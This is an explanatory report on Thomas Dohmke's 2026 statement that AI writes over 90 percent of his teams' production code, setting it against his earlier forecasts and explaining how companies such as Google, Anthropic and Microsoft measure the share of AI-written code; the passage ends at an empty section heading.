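# Thomas Dohmke's statement that AI writes over 90 percent of his teams' code

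## What Dohmke said in 2026 and what he had forecast

Thomas Dohmke is a German software engineer and executive who ran GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing computer code, from 2021 to 2025. In November 2026 he told ODSC, a company that organises data science conferences, that the engineers who now work for him type almost none of their production code themselves and that AI already writes more than 90 percent of it. He had once forecast that reaching that share would take several years.

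Production code is code that runs in a product people use, so the statements exclude experiments and prototypes. They also cover only Dohmke's own teams. Since leaving GitHub he has run a young company called Entire, where the share of code written by AI may differ from that at a bank or a car maker.

AI-written code here means code whose text a model produced, even if a person requested, edited or approved it. If an engineer decides what to build and rejects three attempts before accepting the fourth, the result still counts as AI-written. The AI share is the amount of AI-written code divided by the amount of all code, measured in a unit such as lines or characters.

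AI can write most of a team's code without anyone typing less than before. If a developer who has always typed 1,000 lines a month now has a model write another 9,000, the AI share is 90 percent, but the developer still types as much as before. According to Dohmke's remark about typing, however, his teams have almost stopped typing code.

The 90 percent figure from 2026 makes sense only as a share of the code that Dohmke's teams produce themselves, not of everything that runs inside a product. Most programs rely on open-source code, which volunteers and companies publish for anyone to reuse, and people typed most of that code years ago. In a mid-2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, Dohmke cited a statistic that open-source work underlies 90 percent of the stack of most applications, from the operating system to small libraries.

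### How a change gets into a program

A team keeps its program's code, often thousands of files, in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. Each recorded change is called a commit and includes a short message about what changed. Most teams keep this history with a program called Git, and many pay a company such as GitHub to host the repository so that people in different places can work on it at once. Developers call this kind of hosting service a forge.

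Suppose a web shop wants to let customers save a second delivery address. A developer working by hand finds the files that deal with addresses, types the changes, runs the program's tests and records the work as one or more commits. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the team can look at before it joins the main code. During code review, a colleague reads the changes, asks why the postcode check has disappeared and waits for a correction. Once the colleague is satisfied, the team merges the pull request, accepting the changes into the main code, and customers can soon save a second address.

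AI first entered this process as code completion, which suggests the next words or lines while a person types in an editor. GitHub's Copilot began this way. Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that the tool sends a model the developer's recent keystrokes and the surrounding code, including files open in neighbouring tabs, and shows the best prediction it gets back. A developer might type only a comment or the first line of a function and receive ten lines that sort a list. The web shop's developer would still find the right files, place the cursor, start each piece of code, and accept or ignore the suggestions.

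A coding agent takes a task described in ordinary language, edits files, runs tests and returns a finished change. In 2024 Dohmke defined an agent loosely, as something that uses a model to get a task done by "looping" with it, and he was willing to count even code completion as a simple case. The loop matters in practice because it lets an agent read the error message from a failed test and try again without anyone typing in between. His 2024 example was Copilot Workspace, a GitHub product that split the job among several agents. One helped turn an idea into a specification, another planned where in the repository to make changes, and another wrote them. The developer could edit each agent's output in plain language before going on, and could edit the code at the end.

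With code completion, a developer has to start typing, so the AI share of the code stays some way below 100 percent however good the model is. With an agent, the developer of the delivery-address feature can write two sentences of English and no code, so the AI share can come close to 100 percent even if the developer still makes every important decision about the feature.

### From GitHub to Entire

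Dohmke grew up in East Berlin and learned to program at about eleven, on a computer in his school's geography lab. According to his AI Engineer conference biography, *Thomas Dohmke*, he studied computer engineering at the Technische Universität Berlin, earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at the University of Glasgow, and worked at DaimlerChrysler and Bosch. He then co-founded HockeyApp, a maker of tools for mobile app developers, which Microsoft bought in 2014. When Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, Dohmke managed the integration and moved to GitHub, where he became chief executive in 2021.

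Copilot was by then in preview. Dohmke traces its origin to a video call in June 2020, when GitHub staff had early access to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and a colleague, Oege de Moor, began asking it for code. GitHub and OpenAI tuned the model further. By August it could solve 92 percent of a set of coding exercises written by GitHub's senior engineers, but only about 52 percent of the functions taken from real open-source Python projects. Dohmke attributed the gap to the exercises' clearer specifications. By mid-2024 Copilot had more than 1.8 million paying subscribers, and Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that those who had used it for a while no longer wanted to work without it.

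Dohmke announced his departure from GitHub in August 2025. In his farewell letter to the staff, *Auf Wiedersehen, GitHub*, he looked ahead to "a new gold rush of software" and credited GitHub with starting it. He then co-founded Entire, which competes with GitHub. *Ex-GitHub chief's Entire opens distributed Git network for the AI agent era* (Riley, 2026) reported that the company opened a network for hosting Git repositories in July 2026. A full platform followed on 26 October, a few weeks before the ODSC interview. *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke’s startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative* (Kelly, 2026) described it as a forge with GitHub's basic functions, designed for people and agents working together, in which every developer has a dedicated server. Entire advertises that developers can send commits to it up to 89 times faster than to GitHub. A person who sends commits a few times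 a day would gain little from this, but a company that runs many agents at once would gain more. The platform also replaces the pull request with a feature called Trails. According to *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents* (Bishop, 2026), agents in Trails score each change so that developers can merge without reading every line.

Entire sells to teams that use agents to write their code, so Dohmke gains if more teams work that way. In *GitHub’s Ex-CEO Bets On a Future in Which Humans No Longer Look*, Holmes described the company as a bet that people will stop looking at code. Dohmke's financial interest is a reason to ask how typical his teams are. It is a weaker reason to doubt what he says about them, because engineers at a company selling tools for agents would be unlikely to write code by hand.

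Rajeev Rajan, the chief technology officer of the software company Atlassian, has described teams that work like Entire's. He spoke on stage with Dohmke about what an "AI-native" team looks like, in a discussion hosted by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. Rajan said that engineers on some Atlassian teams write basically no lines of code, because agents write all of it. He was describing only some teams at a large company that has older products to maintain, whereas Entire has been able to choose its people and methods from the start.

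### The forecasts in order

In June 2022, in his first keynote as GitHub's chief executive, Dohmke forecast that Copilot would write 80 percent of code in five years "in those files where it's enabled", as he recalled two years later. That puts the target date at June 2027. Copilot's usage data had shown a year before the keynote, during the preview, that it was writing 25 percent of the Python code in files where developers had it turned on. Dohmke found this so hard to believe that GitHub's leaders had the team verify the data. By the time of the keynote, the figure had risen to 40 percent.

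The last few words of that forecast limit it to files with Copilot on. If a developer produces 1,000 lines in such files and Copilot supplies 800 of them, the forecast comes true. But if colleagues without Copilot write another 1,000 lines in the same month, the AI share for the whole team is only 40 percent.

A year later, in a 2023 interview with the online magazine Freethink, Dohmke left out the qualification: "Sooner than later, 80% of the code is going to be written by Copilot." He added that this did not mean that Copilot would replace developers. The percentage is the same as in the keynote, but he did not specify which code he meant or give a date. The forecast also covers only Copilot, which makes it narrower than one about AI in general.

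Dohmke's best-known forecast dates come from the 2024 podcast, but people often repeat the forecast in a form he did not use. According to Sequoia Capital's written summary, he estimated that agents could handle 50 percent of software engineering tasks by 2025 and 90 percent by 2028. In the recording, he was answering rapid-fire questions that called for one-word replies. A host asked in what year "we" would pass "the 50 percent threshold for SWE-agent", and he answered 2025. Asked about 90 percent, he answered 2028, and a moment later called that answer too pessimistic.

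SWE-agent is a coding agent that researchers at Princeton University released in 2024. They tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. A system receives a project's repository and the text of a report or request, then changes the code. It succeeds if the project's tests then pass. According to the podcast's introduction, Dohmke hints at future progress on SWE-bench, so the exchange was almost certainly about scores on this benchmark. A score of 90 percent means that a system solves 90 percent of the benchmark's problems, not that agents do 90 percent of engineers' work or write 90 percent of the code.

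Dohmke himself made that distinction elsewhere in the same conversation. He said that a model with the right context could already write better code than the average developer. But he said that building software also involves "a thousand, if not ten thousand decisions", such as which database to use, and he thought that models at the time could not make them while taking all the constraints into account. When the hosts asked whether models would acquire creativity and systems thinking (the ability to see how the parts of a large program affect one another) within five years, he answered "Maybe".

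### The 22 interviews of August 2025

In August 2025, shortly before he announced his departure, Dohmke published the essay "Developers, Reinvented", based on interviews he and his colleagues had held with 22 developers who already used AI tools heavily. The essay describes how developers progress through four stages, from sceptics who give up on the tools after a few errors to "strategists" who direct several agents at once. It also contains the 90 percent figure closest to his 2026 statement. About half of the interviewees expected AI to write 90 percent of their code within two years, and the other half expected it within five.

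Conffab's *Developers, Reinvented* (2025), a commentary on a site that publishes conference talks, rightly pointed out that the sample of interviewees was very small and drawn from those most enthusiastic about the technology, and that GitHub's chief executive had a large stake in the answer. People who have reorganised their work around a tool because they found it useful will tend to expect more from it than people who tried it and stopped. Interviews with 22 of them can show how heavy users work and what they expect for themselves, but cannot give a date for developers in general. The even split between two years and five would be too rough to give one anyway.

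Another of Dohmke's findings has proved more useful for interpreting the percentages. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Dohmke wrote that developers rarely named "time saved" as the main benefit of agents. They talked about greater ambition, and Dohmke concluded that companies should change how they measure success with these tools. If he was right, the AI share can rise both because agents take over code that people would otherwise have typed and because they write code that nobody would have attempted before. A team that goes from 20 percent to 90 percent may have handed most of its old work to agents, kept that work and used agents to add a great deal of new code, or done some of each.

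Another forecast attributed to Dohmke may not be his. Buteau's *Lessons from Thomas Dohmke*, a collection of his remarks, quotes him as saying that AI could produce up to 90 percent of all code in two to five years. It credits the forecast to DLD, a technology conference, along with the advice to embrace AI or get out of this career. But ThakiCloud, a blog that discussed the essay at length, traced nearly the same advice to the 22 interviews. If the advice came from the essay, the forecast probably did too, since the interviewees gave exactly the same range of "two to five years". In that case, the developers' expectation has been presented as Dohmke's own, and "their code" has become "all code".

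### The forecasts set against the 2026 statement

| When | Forecast | What it counts | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 80 percent | Code in files with Copilot turned on | June 2027 | Undecided |
| 2023 | 80 percent | "The code", written by Copilot | No date | Undecided |
| Mid-2024 | 50 percent, then 90 percent | Most likely problems solved on SWE-bench | 2025 and 2028 | Met, the 90 percent early |
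| August 2025 | 90 percent | The 22 interviewees' own code | 2027 to 2030 | Passed early at Entire; undecided for the interviewees |
| Date uncertain | 90 percent | "All code" | Two to five years on | Undecided |

The ODSC statement is most comparable to the expectation of August 2025, since both concern AI writing 90 percent of the code that a particular group of developers produces. The more optimistic half of the interviewees expected to reach that level by August 2027 at the latest. Dohmke's teams had passed it by November 2026, at least nine months before that date and years earlier than the more cautious half expected. That is surprisingly fast, even allowing for the fact that Entire's engineers and the 22 interviewees are different people. Only the interviewees' own repositories could show whether they were right about themselves.

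Models have passed both marks from the 2024 podcast on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark with 500 problems that human engineers checked for fairness. They passed 90 percent well before 2028, so Dohmke was right when he added that his answer was too pessimistic. His 2026 statement doesn't add to this result, because it is about the share of a company's code that AI writes, which depends on how much the company lets AI write as well as on what the models can do.

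The ODSC statement also cannot settle the popular version of that forecast, in which agents do 90 percent of software engineering tasks by 2028, because writing code is only part of the work. In 2024 Dohmke said that compliance, security, accessibility and privacy rules helped keep his developers' backlogs long, along with the thousands of technical decisions that he thought models could not yet make. Agents might write every line of a program while people did most of this other work. The 2028 date is also still two years away.

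The forecast from the 2022 keynote has half a year left, and its unit of measurement is outdated. It assumed that a person writes code in an editor, with Copilot either on or off in the file. An agent changes files across a whole repository, often with no editor open, and may come from a company other than GitHub. The forecast could prove true in GitHub's telemetry, but we would learn little from that about how people now write software. The work of Entire's teams is relevant to the forecast only if they use Copilot in an editor. The 2023 remark is a weaker forecast because it has no date and so can never be proved wrong.

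The widest claim is about "all code", and one company's experience cannot settle it. The phrase could mean all the code written in a given year or all the code in existence, and the AI share can differ greatly between the two. If a firm's staff typed ten million lines over several decades and AI writes all of the million lines the firm adds this year, the AI share is 100 percent of the new code and about 9 percent of the whole repository.

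At Entire the two readings are nearly the same, because the company is so new that it has hardly any old code. Banks have far more. In 2024 Dohmke said he had never met a bank that did not run some COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, on a mainframe. The people who wrote those programs had retired. He said Copilot could explain the old code and write tests for it, but nobody could yet convert it at the press of a button.

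## How the share of AI-written code is calculated

An AI share such as Dohmke's 90 percent comes from a single division:

AI share = AI-written units ÷ all units

Calculating the share of AI-written code requires choosing which unit to use, when to count, and which code to include in the total. Different choices can produce very different percentages for the same team.

### Units, timing and totals

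Counting characters suits code completion, because a person may type half a line and accept the rest from a model. Lines are easier to count once the code is in a repository, since Git compares versions line by line. But a line count treats a long calculation on one line the same as a single closing bracket.

Commits are a less consistent unit, because some agents make more of them per pull request than others. Amplifying, a site that tracks agents' public work on GitHub, reports that Google's agent Jules makes about 3.4 commits per pull request and GitHub's Copilot agent about 2. A team could therefore change its AI share of commits by switching between these agents, even if the code stayed the same. Commits also differ in size. In a sample from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with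 28 for commits by people in the same projects. Counting commits would probably understate how much of the code the agent wrote.

Pull requests often mix human-typed and AI-written code, so anyone counting AI-written pull requests needs a rule for the mixed ones. The AI company Anthropic gives business customers of its coding agent, Claude Code, a dashboard that counts a pull request toward the AI total if it contains at least one AI-written line. A pull request with one such line and 499 human-typed ones therefore counts as much as one the agent wrote entirely.

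The share also depends on when the code is counted, because much of the code that a model generates is never merged into the main codebase. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote around 50 percent of the lines Anthropic merged, but closer to 90 percent of all code that was of any use, including scripts that someone ran once. By May 2026 the share of merged lines had passed 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, while the company's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more with scripts and experiments included. Dohmke was talking about production code, so the share of merged lines is the closer comparison.

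The total may cover the whole repository or only new code, and it may include files generated by programs and third-party libraries copied into the repository. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) studied pull requests in 215 open-source repositories and found that 34.1 percent of the lines in people's pull requests were in folders for such material, compared with under 4 percent for agents' pull requests. Counting those folders credits people with a lot of code they didn't write and lowers the AI share.

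### Google's measure for code completion

Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, published an exact definition for the company's code completion tool:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

A developer who types 40 characters and accepts a 60-character AI suggestion has an AI share of 60 percent. Google's engineers had an AI share of 50 percent in June 2024. Two years earlier, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reported that the code completion tool had added 2.6 percent of all code.

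Chandra and Tabachnyk called this kind of percentage a "rough measure" of the tool's impact. One reason to agree is that the definition counts all the characters in a suggestion once the developer accepts it, even if the developer deletes most of them a minute later.

Pasted text makes a much bigger difference. The 2024 definition excludes it, but in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) calculated the share both ways for the same four weeks of March 2025. The share was 70.6 percent without pasted text and 28.7 percent with pastes of under 1,000 characters in the denominator. These figures imply that of every 100 characters counted in the second calculation, the model supplied about 29, people typed about 12, and about 59 were pasted.

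Both percentages are defensible. The formula treats all pastes alike, whether or not they add new code to the project. Ignoring a paste makes sense when a developer moves a function from one file to another, because the developer has written nothing new. But a function pasted from a website or a chatbot is new to the project, and in the chatbot's case AI wrote it.

TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives Google's current figure as 75 percent of new code. Agents now write whole changes as well, so the figure may not be based on the 2024 definition.

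### Why agents need another measure

Google's definition compares the code a person types in an editor with the suggestions they accept there. An agent can make a whole change without anyone typing or accepting anything, so the formula would either have nothing to count or always give 100 percent.

Counting everything the agent generates, including failed attempts, would be worse, because an agent that needed five attempts at a function would contribute more characters than one that got it right the first time.

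It is more sensible to count code when it is merged, as Anthropic says its dashboard does. When a team merges a pull request, the dashboard lists the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to two days after. It then compares the sessions' output with the merged lines, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. It skips generated files, blank lines and lines of three characters or fewer. If a developer has changed more than 20 percent of a piece of Claude Code's output, that piece no longer counts as Claude Code's.

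Anthropic calls the result a deliberate underestimate. The 20 percent rule excludes some code that this report counts as AI-written, because here a model's text stays AI-written after a person edits it. The dashboard also measures only Claude Code's share. If half the team uses a competitor's agent, that agent's lines count toward the total but not toward Claude Code's share.

### Typing and direction

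None of these measures records how much a person directed the work. A developer who merges the output of a one-sentence request without reading it has an AI share of 100 percent, and so does one who writes a three-page specification and reads every change.

Actual practice varies about as widely. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes some developers who approve an agent's every action and others who let it take a bug report and submit a finished pull request on its own. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review the code instead of typing it. Dohmke's remark that people on his teams type almost none of their production code is consistent with any of these arrangements. Telling them apart would require the prompts, rejected attempts and corrections, which a count of lines leaves out.

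### How authorship gets recorded

Git records which person or account made each commit, but not whether a person typed the lines in it, so a team has to get that information from another source.

The best source for code completion is the editor's log, which can separate typed characters from accepted suggestions as they appear. The log doesn't record anything that happens outside that editor, including the work of an agent running in a separate window. Outsiders also can't check the log against the repository, because code completion leaves no explicit trace there, as Robbes and colleagues point out.

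Many agents add a line to the commit message that names them as co-author, and some commit under their own accounts. But users can switch these marks off, and Amplifying found no usable public signal for 12 of the 34 agents it tracks. Some teams also "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can erase the agent's name.

Counts of AI-written code miss different amounts depending on which records they use. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code, but a search for the agent's own account found only 3.3 percent of them. They also compared their commits with a separate collection of pull requests, in which OpenAI's agent Codex had 814,522 and Claude Code had 5,137. Codex had only 843 commits in their own data, so commits alone would suggest that hardly anyone used it.

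Labels can also overstate an agent's contribution, because each one covers a whole commit or pull request. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents in a widely used dataset. Agents had made the substantive changes in 67.1 percent, agents and people had both contributed in 21.8 percent, and a person had done the work in 6.2 percent. The rest were unclear.

If there is no log or label, a classifier can guess from the code's style whether AI wrote it, but this is the weakest method. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) reports that one classifier misclassified 14 percent of samples in Java and C++, which it had seen in training, and 20 percent in JavaScript, which it had not. Another misclassified 38 percent of the JavaScript samples. If a classifier misclassified 38 percent of both AI-written and human-written code,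 it would report an AI share of about 60 percent for a repository where the true share was 90 percent, and 38 percent for one written entirely by people.

Better classifiers may not solve the problem, since models learn from code that people wrote. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test of such classifiers, found that they often labeled code as human-written when it came from StarCoder, a family of models trained mainly on open-source code.

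#### Entire's Checkpoints

Dohmke's company, Entire, records authorship as developers work. It calls the full exchange between a developer and an agent a "session", which includes prompts, replies, commands and file changes. When someone commits code, the software saves the part of the session behind that commit as a Checkpoint and puts the Checkpoint's ID in the commit message. A colleague can later trace a line of code to its commit, and then to the prompt that led to it.

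The software separates the agent's lines from the developer's by comparing snapshots of the files. Danjou's *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, which examines the open-source code, reports that the software takes a snapshot each time the developer submits a prompt, before the agent starts work. It attributes any changes since the agent's last turn to the developer. Those changes presumably include any text the developer accepted from a code completion tool, which would make the AI share too low.

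Danjou gives an example record with 150 agent lines, 25 lines that a person added and 10 agent lines that a person modified. The record lists the agent's share as 85.7 percent, which is 150 divided by 175, so the 10 modified lines don't affect it. Under Anthropic's rule, some of them might not have counted toward the agent's total.

Checkpoints are less reliable for single lines. Entire has a command that shows where each line in a file came from, but according to its documentation, each label describes the whole commit. A line that a developer corrected by hand inside an AI commit is still labeled as AI. The label for human work means only that the commit has no record of an agent, so if the software fails to capture a session, the agent's code is labeled as human until someone attaches the session.

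Accounts differ on whether squashing commits breaks the link between code and its Checkpoint. Danjou wrote that it does, because the line with the ID disappears. Scarlett (2026), in *The Entire CLI*, a company post revised in August, lists squashing among the operations the link can survive. The ID is part of the commit message, so the outcome should depend on whether the new message keeps it. Even if it does, Git may attribute a line of code to a different commit than before. Checkpoints should therefore give a good AI share for code when it is committed, and a less certain one for the code that remains a year later.

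### One team's week

In a hypothetical example, a team merges 18,000 lines written by agents and 2,000 lines typed by people in one week. The changes come in 100 pull requests. Agents open 40 and people open 60, though agents also wrote most of the code in those 60. Some months later, 9,000 of the agents' lines and 1,600 of the typed lines are still in the program.

| What someone counts | AI | All | AI share |
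|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 18,000 | 20,000 | 90 percent |
| Pull requests, by who opened them | 40 | 100 | 40 percent |
| Lines still present months later | 9,000 | 10,600 | 85 percent |

The 40 percent is low because a developer counts as the author of a pull request they open, even if an agent wrote the change. Under Anthropic's rule, which counts a pull request as AI-written if it has at least one AI-written line, the same 100 pull requests could give a share close to 100 percent.

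In the example, half of the agents' lines disappear, compared with a fifth of the typed ones, which makes agents' code less durable than it seems to be in practice. Rahman and colleagues report that in real open-source projects, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0 percent of agents' lines and 34.5 percent of people's by the end of 2025. At those rates, the invented team's share would rise slightly, to 91 percent. *Will It Survive?* (2026), which covers the same repositories, also found no sign that people replace agents' code sooner than human-written code. However, the size of the difference depends on the method, and for the agent Devin, so does whether its code lasts longer than people's.

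If the invented team typed 2,000 lines a week before it had agents, and merged nothing else, its output has grown tenfold while its people type as much as before. A second team might have typed 20,000 lines a week before it had agents, and now types 2,000 while agents write the other 18,000. Its AI share is the same, but its people type a tenth as much as before.

To distinguish the two teams, one has to know how much the output grew:

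typing now ÷ typing before = growth in output × (1 − AI share)

This is 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the first team and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for the second. The formula assumes that people typed all of the old code and all of the new code that AI did not write.

Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. Eight times 0.2 is 1.6, so the lines not credited to Claude could be as much as 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Anthropic's explanation is that those lines include generated files and AI-written code not recorded as such. This is plausible, but the 80 percent figure alone doesn't show that engineers now type less.

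Ten times the code also doesn't mean ten times the useful work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, believes that Anthropic's researchers have become much more productive, but he argues that line counts exaggerate the gain. People now have AI write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers' finished pull requests were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI.

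Wordy code also raises the AI share. If the invented team's agents use twice as many lines as a person would, a person could have done the same work in 9,000 lines instead of 18,000. By that count, the agents' share that week was 9,000 out of 11,000 lines, or 82 percent.

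## Figures published by companies and individual developers

Few companies explain how they calculate the share of their code that AI writes. Executives usually give a round percentage in a speech or an interview, without saying whether it counts characters, lines or pull requests. The figures still leave little doubt that the share has risen. In 2021 Copilot was writing a quarter of the code in some files, and by January 2026 engineers at two AI companies were reporting that AI wrote 100 percent of their code.

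### The first percentages

Copilot's 25 percent seems to have come from GitHub's own employees, who received the tool three or four months before the company announced it in June 2021. In a May 2025 interview with Forward Future, an AI news outlet, Dohmke said that the share varied by language. Copilot did better in Python and worse in C and C++, which he attributed to C's dependence on header files, separate files that declare what the rest of a program can use. The variation made GitHub more confident in the measurement, presumably because a counting error would have affected every language alike. Two companies using the same tool could therefore have had quite different AI shares because one wrote in Python and the other in C. Dohmke gave no newer average and said only that the share was "even higher now".

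Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of all new code at the company (McKenna, 2024). The figure excludes the large amount of code already in Google's repository, and Pichai did not specify the unit of measurement.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the company's figure in April 2025. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) puts it at about 30 percent and adds that the software company Salesforce had given a similar one. *Інженер Microsoft заявив про кінець епохи ручного коду* (InternetUA, 2026) puts it at 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories, again with no unit. Nadella more probably meant new code than everything stored there, because AI could have reached that share of the total only by replacing a large part of several decades' work, or adding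 a comparable amount, within a few years.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026

By autumn 2025 Google's share had risen to 50 percent, and in April 2026 Pichai announced that it had reached 75 percent. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* that Pichai also said engineers approve the AI-generated code. The 75 percent therefore counts code that a person has checked, so it is closer to a measure of merged code than of everything the models produced.

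These numbers don't match Google's published measure for code completion, which had already reached 50 percent four months before Pichai said "more than a quarter". Pichai's earlier figures may have included pasted text, which the published measure leaves out. With pastes counted, that measure was 28.7 percent for March 2025, close to the roughly 30 percent that Kanchwala gives for Google in 2025. This explanation is a guess based on those two numbers, and it doesn't cover how Google now counts the work of agents.

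As AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25 to 75 percent, the share not written by AI fell by two-thirds. Unless Google's total output of new code at least tripled in those eighteen months, its engineers now type less code than before.

Pichai described the new way of working as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising groups of agents, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). His example was a complex code migration, which means moving a program to a different language, library or system. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that agents and developers finished it six times faster than they could have a year earlier. In July, he gave no newer percentage but said that a team working on the Chrome browser expected to finish a two-year reorganisation of its code in three months (Pichai, *Q2 2026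 earnings call*, 2026). Jobs like these can raise the AI share a great deal because they change many lines of code without changing what the program does.

Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of 2026, but Meta's internal target for the year is for 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they commit. If all engineers committed equal amounts, Meta could reach that target with AI involved in about 49 percent of its code (0.65 × 0.75). Engineers can also use AI for code without having it write all of that code. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, reported that AI generates 65 percent of its new code, which is easier to compare with Google's figure.

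On 3 September 2026 David Fowler, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wrote on X, "Typing code is absolutely over." This is the best-known statement from Microsoft that year, but it contains no figure. Fowler leads work on Aspire, a set of tools for building programs made up of several connected services. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft engineer says 'typing code is absolutely over'* (2026), those tools now let an agent start the services, read their logs, find an error, restart the faulty part and test again. Previously, a developer would have copied the error message into a chat window. Fowler's team had pointed out in April that generating code is different from delivering a working application.

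InternetUA notes that Fowler was giving a personal opinion, and Fowler did not say how much of Microsoft's code people still type. His remark resembles Dohmke's about typing, but Fowler was judging the profession, whereas Dohmke was describing particular teams. Nadella's percentage is little help in testing Fowler's remark because it predates the agents that led many developers to stop typing code.

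### Anthropic, from forecast to merged lines

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. At Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the merged code until February 2025, when the company released Claude Code as a preview.

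In September, when the six months in Amodei's forecast ended, he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Only the top of that range met the forecast of 90 percent. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, at the company's Dreamforce conference that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied that he meant many teams, "not uniformly".

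MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* omitted the qualification from its headline and changed "many" teams to "most" in the text. Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged across the company that autumn, and believed that only a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached 90 percent. It concluded that the forecast had probably failed, and criticised Amodei for not saying so clearly. Nobody can check his claim about client companies without knowing which ones he meant.

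The team that builds Claude Code was almost certainly one of those that had reached 90 percent. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a talk at QCon San Francisco 2025, Wolff said the team ships 90 percent of its production code with its own agentic tools. Of the figures here, Wolff's is the closest to Dohmke's, since it concerns the production code of a team that builds tools for coding with agents. Such a team has a reason to use AI even when typing would be quicker, because it can learn from each failure what to fix. Redwood Research made a similar point about Anthropic as a whole, whose staff may increase the share of code written by AI to learn what the tools can do.

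In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote 100 percent of his code and that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before. In an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests is about one every 18 minutes, so he was presumably running several agents at once. Cherny also said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Nolan that month that the figure was between 70 and 90 percent company-wide and about 90 percent for Claude Code. Neither Cherny nor the spokesperson specified the unit behind these percentages.

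The figure of more than 80 percent for May 2026 is better evidence, because Anthropic specified that it counted merged lines and explained what the count misses. Redwood Research had urged the company to publish a figure like this instead of making offhand remarks. Redwood had also guessed that reaching 90 percent would take 9 to 15 months from the date of the forecast, that is, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's count doesn't show whether that guess was right, because the true share in May could have been 90 percent or somewhat less.

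The accuracy of Amodei's forecast therefore depends on whose code it covers. Some Anthropic teams had probably reached 90 percent by around the deadline, but the company as a whole had not. If he meant the whole software industry, he was wrong by a wide margin, since even Google was at 50 percent that autumn. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he forecast more broadly that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027, and a high share of AI-written code would not be enough to prove him right.

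Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, forecast that AI would generate 95 percent of all code within five years, or by about 2030. Going from 90 to 95 percent is harder than it looks, because it halves the share of code that people write. Scott's "all code" is ambiguous in the same way as the forecast often attributed to Dohmke. If it means new code, Google's rise to 75 percent makes the forecast look reasonable, perhaps even cautious. If it means all existing code, AI would have to produce 19 times as much as people have written and kept since the 1950s.

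### OpenAI's experiment with no typed code

In January 2026, a researcher at OpenAI who posts on X as "roon" also reported 100 percent, for personal work. OpenAI's more detailed account, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), describes a team that had spent five months building a product with no manually written code. Codex wrote the application, tests, documentation and configuration. People inside OpenAI used the product every day and outsiders were trying an early version, so at least some of this was production code by most definitions. The team estimated that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

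The team decided at the start that AI would write 100 percent of the code. The result shows that a team can build and run a product this way, which is a stronger finding than any percentage in a speech. But it doesn't show how much code OpenAI's engineers would choose to type without that rule.

| When | Whose code | AI share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Copilot's first users | 25 percent | Code in files with Copilot turned on |
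| October 2024 | Google | Over 25 percent | New code, no unit given |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | 20 to 30 percent | Code in its repositories, no unit given |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50 percent | New code, no unit given |
| October 2025 | "Many teams" at Anthropic | 90 percent | No unit given |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70 to 90 percent | No unit given |
| February 2026 | One OpenAI product | 100 percent | Lines |
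| April 2026 | Google | 75 percent | New code that engineers approved, no unit given |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80 percent | Merged lines |
| November 2026 | Dohmke's teams | Over 90 percent | Production code, no unit given |

### Developers who do not sell coding models

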